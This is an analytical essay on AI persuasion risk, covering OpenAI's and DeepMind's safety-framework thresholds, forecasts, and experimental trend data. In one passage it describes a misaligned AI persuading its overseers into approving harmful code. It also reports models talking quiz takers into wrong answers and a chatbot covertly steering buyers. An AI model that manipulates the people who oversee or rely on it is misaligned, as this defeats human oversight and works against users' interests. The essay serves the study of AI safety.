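Many safety readers treat a persuasion experiment as evidence about future models. If models become more persuasive as they become more capable, a small effect today is a poor guide to the effect in a few years, and companies and governments need to prepare early. Several controlled comparisons show newer models persuading better than older ones. But persuasiveness has grown less than a comparison of figures from different studies suggests, because the later studies also used longer conversations and much more text.

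### How persuasion could become dangerous

Skilled human persuaders are scarce, and each can hold only a few conversations a day. Once a model matches their skill, anyone with access to it can get equally skilled persuasion for almost nothing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first policy on catastrophic risks, therefore defined a model's persuasive capability by the kind of human persuasion the model can make cheap. A modest rise in skill could matter a great deal if it let a model match a canvasser's visit for the price of a spam message.

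Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways this could concentrate power. Rich campaigns, companies and governments could buy the best systems and defeat opponents with a stronger case. Even if everyone had the same access, the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also spread power, for example by helping a small charity compete with a wealthy rival.

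A misaligned AI, whose goals differ from what its developers intended, could also use persuasion on the people who oversee it. For example, an engineer might ask a model whether code it wrote is safe to install. If the model can talk the engineer into approving harmful code, it doesn't need to break through any security system. The closest experimental evidence is the online quiz in which Claude talked people into wrong answers more often than human persuaders did. But quiz takers trusted Claude less after catching it in a mistake, and a professional auditor would have more time and better tools.

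By 2020, before ChatGPT, writers on AI safety forums already feared that better tools for persuasion would gradually weaken society's ability to reason together, and so its ability to deal with other dangers, including those from AI. The argument requires only a small advantage in persuasion, which could be enough to help one ideology spread faster than its rivals.

### An early forecast and its doubts

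Barnes gave a more detailed forecast in 2021 in *Risks from AI persuasion*. Barnes argued that persuasion suits machine learning because conversations are short and developers can ask people right afterwards what they think. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute training conversations. That is more than 500 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues later used to train the reward model that chose their chatbots' replies.

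Barnes considered three kinds of persuasive AI and estimated how likely each was to become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, given about $100 million of dedicated effort:

| Kind of AI | What it would do to about half of the people who use it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Companion | Influence their opinions about as much as a charismatic partner would | 30% |
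| Assistant | Earn their trust on questions they can check, and so gain it on questions they can't | 30% |
| Highly competent persuader | Become their most trusted source, even after a warning that it may lie | 15% |

Barnes called these numbers "very made-up". The persuasion experiments since then have mostly tested short conversations, and the eight-week field experiment limited its chatbot to passing remarks. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about how persuasive a companion or assistant could be to someone who has relied on it for years.

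Barnes also gave reasons for doubt. Being easy to manipulate would have been a disadvantage for our ancestors, so evolution should have left few simple ways to control people. The CIA's MK Ultra program looked for such methods with little success. Barnes thought people had probably exaggerated the influence of social media, and guessed that the threat from persuasion was about a tenth as large as the threat from more standard failures of AI alignment.

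In a 2023 remark quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general ...". If he is right, a model could become dangerously persuasive while still unremarkable at other tasks, so developers would need to test for persuasion separately.

### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI made persuasion one of four risk categories in its 2023 framework, alongside cyberattacks, model autonomy, and biological, nuclear and similar weapons. It defined four levels of persuasive capability.

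| Level | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Negligible impact |
| Medium | Like typical human writing or a conversation with a random person | Substantial help for biased journalism, campaigns and ordinary scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Able to get almost anyone to act against their own interests | A weapon for controlling countries and extracting secrets |

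OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model only if the model rated "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and to continue developing it only if it rated "high" or lower. OpenAI called the thresholds speculative and expected to revise them.

One of OpenAI's tests used posts from r/ChangeMyView and asked people to evaluate the arguments. By April 2025, OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). This kind of test can help distinguish "low" from "medium" because it uses ordinary human arguments as a benchmark. It is much less useful for identifying "high" or "critical" models, since evaluating an argument is very different from acting against one's own interests.

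In the 2026 contests, models beat random online workers by 8.2 points, which suggests that they have since passed the human benchmark for "medium". It is unclear whether they have reached "high", because OpenAI's framework did not define a country-wide change agent. They were still far from "critical". Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 percent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader. More than half did not switch sides after talking to the AI, even though they had nothing to lose by switching.

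### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It also left persuasion out of the new "research categories", which cover risks that need more study before the company can set thresholds. At the time, persuasion was rated one level below the point at which the old rules would have blocked a release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

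The new criteria require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the risk could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 framework defined catastrophe similarly and still included persuasion, so the severity requirement alone does not explain the change.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's decision. Under the criteria, a risk is measurable if capability tests closely track the potential for severe harm, but the field experiment suggests that a laboratory score can be a poor guide to influence in ordinary use. Propaganda is also not new, and opinions usually change gradually.

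But the criteria could also support the opposite conclusion. OpenAI counts a harm as new if existing tools could not have caused it at the same scale or cost, and cheap one-to-one persuasion of millions of people might qualify. A country also can't easily rerun an election after discovering that a covert campaign decided it.

Reactions to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework were mixed. Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad about the update but criticized the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. His objection matters for persuasion because extra training has made some models considerably more persuasive. Another safety writer, in *OpenAI rewrote its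 Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the clearer structure and the attention to misalignment but worried about the thresholds, especially for cyberattacks.

In 2023, OpenAI counted tests of deception and social engineering as tests of persuasion. The 2025 version moves deception to a research category on models that undermine their safeguards, and social engineering to one on models that act on their own for long periods. OpenAI kept some of the concern about models deceiving their overseers but dropped the threshold for influence on the public.

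### The thresholds now in force

OpenAI brought manipulation back into its risk policies in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with a California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code helps developers meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. "Harmful manipulation" is one of the framework's four risk categories and covers influence operations and election interference.

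However, the document sets no threshold for manipulation, although it describes three tiers of capability for each of the other three categories. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. Monitoring can catch people who use OpenAI's own products for propaganda, but it can't measure how persuasive a model is before release.

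OpenAI (2026) said when it published the governance document that it still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety policy. In August 2026, it announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes changes concerning security, monitoring and alignment, which followed incidents involving cyberattacks.

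Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction and added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to substantially and systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. According to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the company reviews whether it has reduced the risks to a manageable level before it releases a model that has reached a relevant threshold. In April 2026, the company added lower warning levels in some domains to detect less extreme risks earlier.

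DeepMind's threshold is narrower than OpenAI's old category because it covers manipulation in high-stakes settings, not persuasion in general. A chatbot that wins an argument about bus fares with accurate statistics would not meet it. To apply the threshold, DeepMind still has to judge how people could misuse a model outside the laboratory.

Five of the eight researchers behind the 2026 contests work at the British government's AI Security Institute, which also supported the project. Companies and regulators can use the institute's research to compare models with skilled people, but it doesn't settle how much persuasive ability is too much.

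### Is there a trend?

In late 2022, messages written by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 moved readers by about 2 to 4 points on a 0–100 scale. In the 2026 contests, conversations with newer models moved people by about 14 points. These experiments used different issues, participants, countries and formats, so the gap does not measure how much the models improved.

Comparisons within a study are more reliable. Anthropic found that each generation of Claude wrote more persuasive messages than the one before, though it tested only five models. In the 2025 British experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were probably about the same size. The trend with model size is weaker, since the largest models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones when each wrote a single message.

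The two experiments by Chen and colleagues had different designs, which may explain much of the drop in measured effects between them. The August 2025 models argued for one fixed position, while the November models argued against whatever each participant believed. Claude's effect on immigration opinions was 22.4 percentage points in August, and a newer Claude's was 19.3 points in November. The effect of Grok 4, the same model in both experiments, fell even more, from 18.8 to 12.0 points.

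Grok can serve as a rough common baseline. The table shows how many percentage points each company's model was ahead of Grok 4, calculated from the published effects.

| Models (August, then November) | Immigration, August | Immigration, November | Minimum wage, August | Minimum wage, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 0.2 | 3.8 | −1.0 | 3.8 |
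| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

All three companies' newer models did better against Grok on both issues. This is consistent with models becoming more persuasive, but each figure is uncertain by several points. Using Grok as the baseline would also be misleading if it was unusually bad at arguing against people's existing views. And Gemini 2.5 Flash was a smaller, cheaper kind of model than Gemini 3, so the two differ in more than generation.

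Chen and colleagues go further and conclude that recent gains in general capability have caused a substantial increase in persuasiveness. They base this partly on the newer models beating campaign advertisements, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only matched in their earlier study. But neither of the newer experiments included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some or all of the apparent gain could come from differences between the studies. Repeating one experiment every year, always including the same old model, would give much better evidence.

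The controlled comparisons therefore support a real upward trend but do not establish a precise rate of growth. The trend also does not have to continue for every model. Newer models from three companies readily promoted conspiracy theories, while GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against them, so a developer can make a model more capable without making it willing to persuade on every subject.

### How much comes from conversation and text volume?

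Conversation and the volume of text can explain much of the gap between the early and recent results. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. In the 2026 contests, limiting the AI to human speed and message length made it 4.2 points less persuasive. The two effects overlap because conversations also contain more text. If they carried over to the 2022 experiments, they would explain roughly 4 to 7 of the 11 points separating a typical early message from a recent conversation. Better models and prompts, easier issues and different participants could have contributed to the rest.

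Volume matters even more for the comparison with people, since the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared under those limits. Writing quickly is an advantage, but GPT-3 had it too, so speed alone is not evidence that models are getting better at persuasion. Newer models may have improved by fitting more factual claims into their text.

That kind of improvement may have a ceiling. If the whole 4.2-point difference came from making about 37 claims per conversation instead of 12, each doubling of the number of claims would add about 2.6 points, so the next 2.6 points would require 74 claims. The AI already wrote around 1,900 words per conversation. A typical adult would need about 15 minutes to read twice that much, which is longer than the median conversation lasted.

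This calculation is a rough guide, because a model could make denser or better-chosen claims instead of writing more. Claims may also matter less than the calculation assumes. When Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 conversations, the use of sources, evidence and numbers was not associated with opinion change. Urging people to take a concrete action was most strongly associated with it, although a chatbot may do this mainly after someone has started to agree.

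### The Reddit experiment and existential risk

The Zurich researchers connected how their comments ranked among the forum's users to a threshold for existential risk. *Can AI Change Your View?* cites *Levels of AGI*, a scheme by Morris and colleagues, as the source for that threshold. The scheme grades progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's.

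The scheme grades a system by the share of skilled adults it outperforms, according to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). "Competent" systems reach at least the 50th percentile, "expert" systems the 90th and "virtuoso" systems the 99th. The personalized comments reached the 99th percentile of the forum's users, which matches the virtuoso threshold.

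But the scheme also grades how general a system is. AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, counts as a narrow virtuoso, and nobody considers it an existential threat on that basis. A score on one forum can't show that a system has reached the same level across many tasks. Persuasion could be more dangerous than Go even as a narrow skill, but showing this requires a separate argument about what persuasion could do.

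The data also don't establish virtuoso performance. The scheme compares systems with skilled adults, and the personalized comments reached only the 98th percentile of the forum's "experts". If comments on deleted posts count too, the AI comments as a whole would fall below the 75th percentile of experts, short of even the scheme's "expert" level. Users can also award a delta when they concede only a minor point, so even a very high rate of deltas would not show that a model could talk people into something they strongly opposed.

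### Safety research with consent

Researchers can study the capability trend without secret experiments. In the 2026 contests, Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent from every participant and approval from a committee at Oxford and a review board at the AI Security Institute. The institute does not allow them to share most of the transcripts, partly because these often contain personal data. It also worries that someone could use transcripts labeled with each person's change of opinion to train a more persuasive model. This restriction prevents outsiders from checking most of the conversations.

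Some safety researchers avoid human participants when the subject is dangerous. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, a paper from FAR.AI, measures whether models try to persuade people on subjects such as terrorism, partly because experiments on humans would raise ethical problems. This method can reveal a missing safeguard without exposing anyone to propaganda. It can't show how many people a model would persuade, but FAR.AI argues that an attempt still matters because an argument that fails in a test might influence a more vulnerable person.

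Many people who take AI risk seriously also doubt how large the threat from persuasion is. Barnes ranked persuasion well below other dangers, and Tadepalli and Linch see little sign of AI changing minds on a large scale so far. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves expect limited attention and restricted access to messaging platforms to slow the spread of AI persuasion. They add that differences in a message's reach tend to matter more than differences in its persuasiveness.

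### Wrongs below the threshold

Rules designed for catastrophes can fail to cover serious wrongs. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed the release of "medium" models even though the company expected them to help scammers significantly. Losing one's savings to a scam is a serious harm, but it would take an enormous number of such losses to reach the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that the framework treats as catastrophic. OpenAI has other safeguards for smaller harms, but those harms do not trigger the framework's strictest requirements.

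The same gap appears in how safety readers judge experiments, because average opinion change does not measure whether a system deceives people or works against their interests. The account that posed as a rape survivor on r/ChangeMyView deceived people whether or not its comments were unusually persuasive. The chatbot that steered book buyers while hiding its purpose posed no threat to democracy, but it worked against the interests of the people it was supposed to help.

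Waiting for a trend can also delay protection for people who already need it. A warning label, a ban on fake identities or a right to know who pays for a chatbot's advice would be useful at today's level of persuasiveness. People deceived by models would have just as much reason to object if the models stopped improving.
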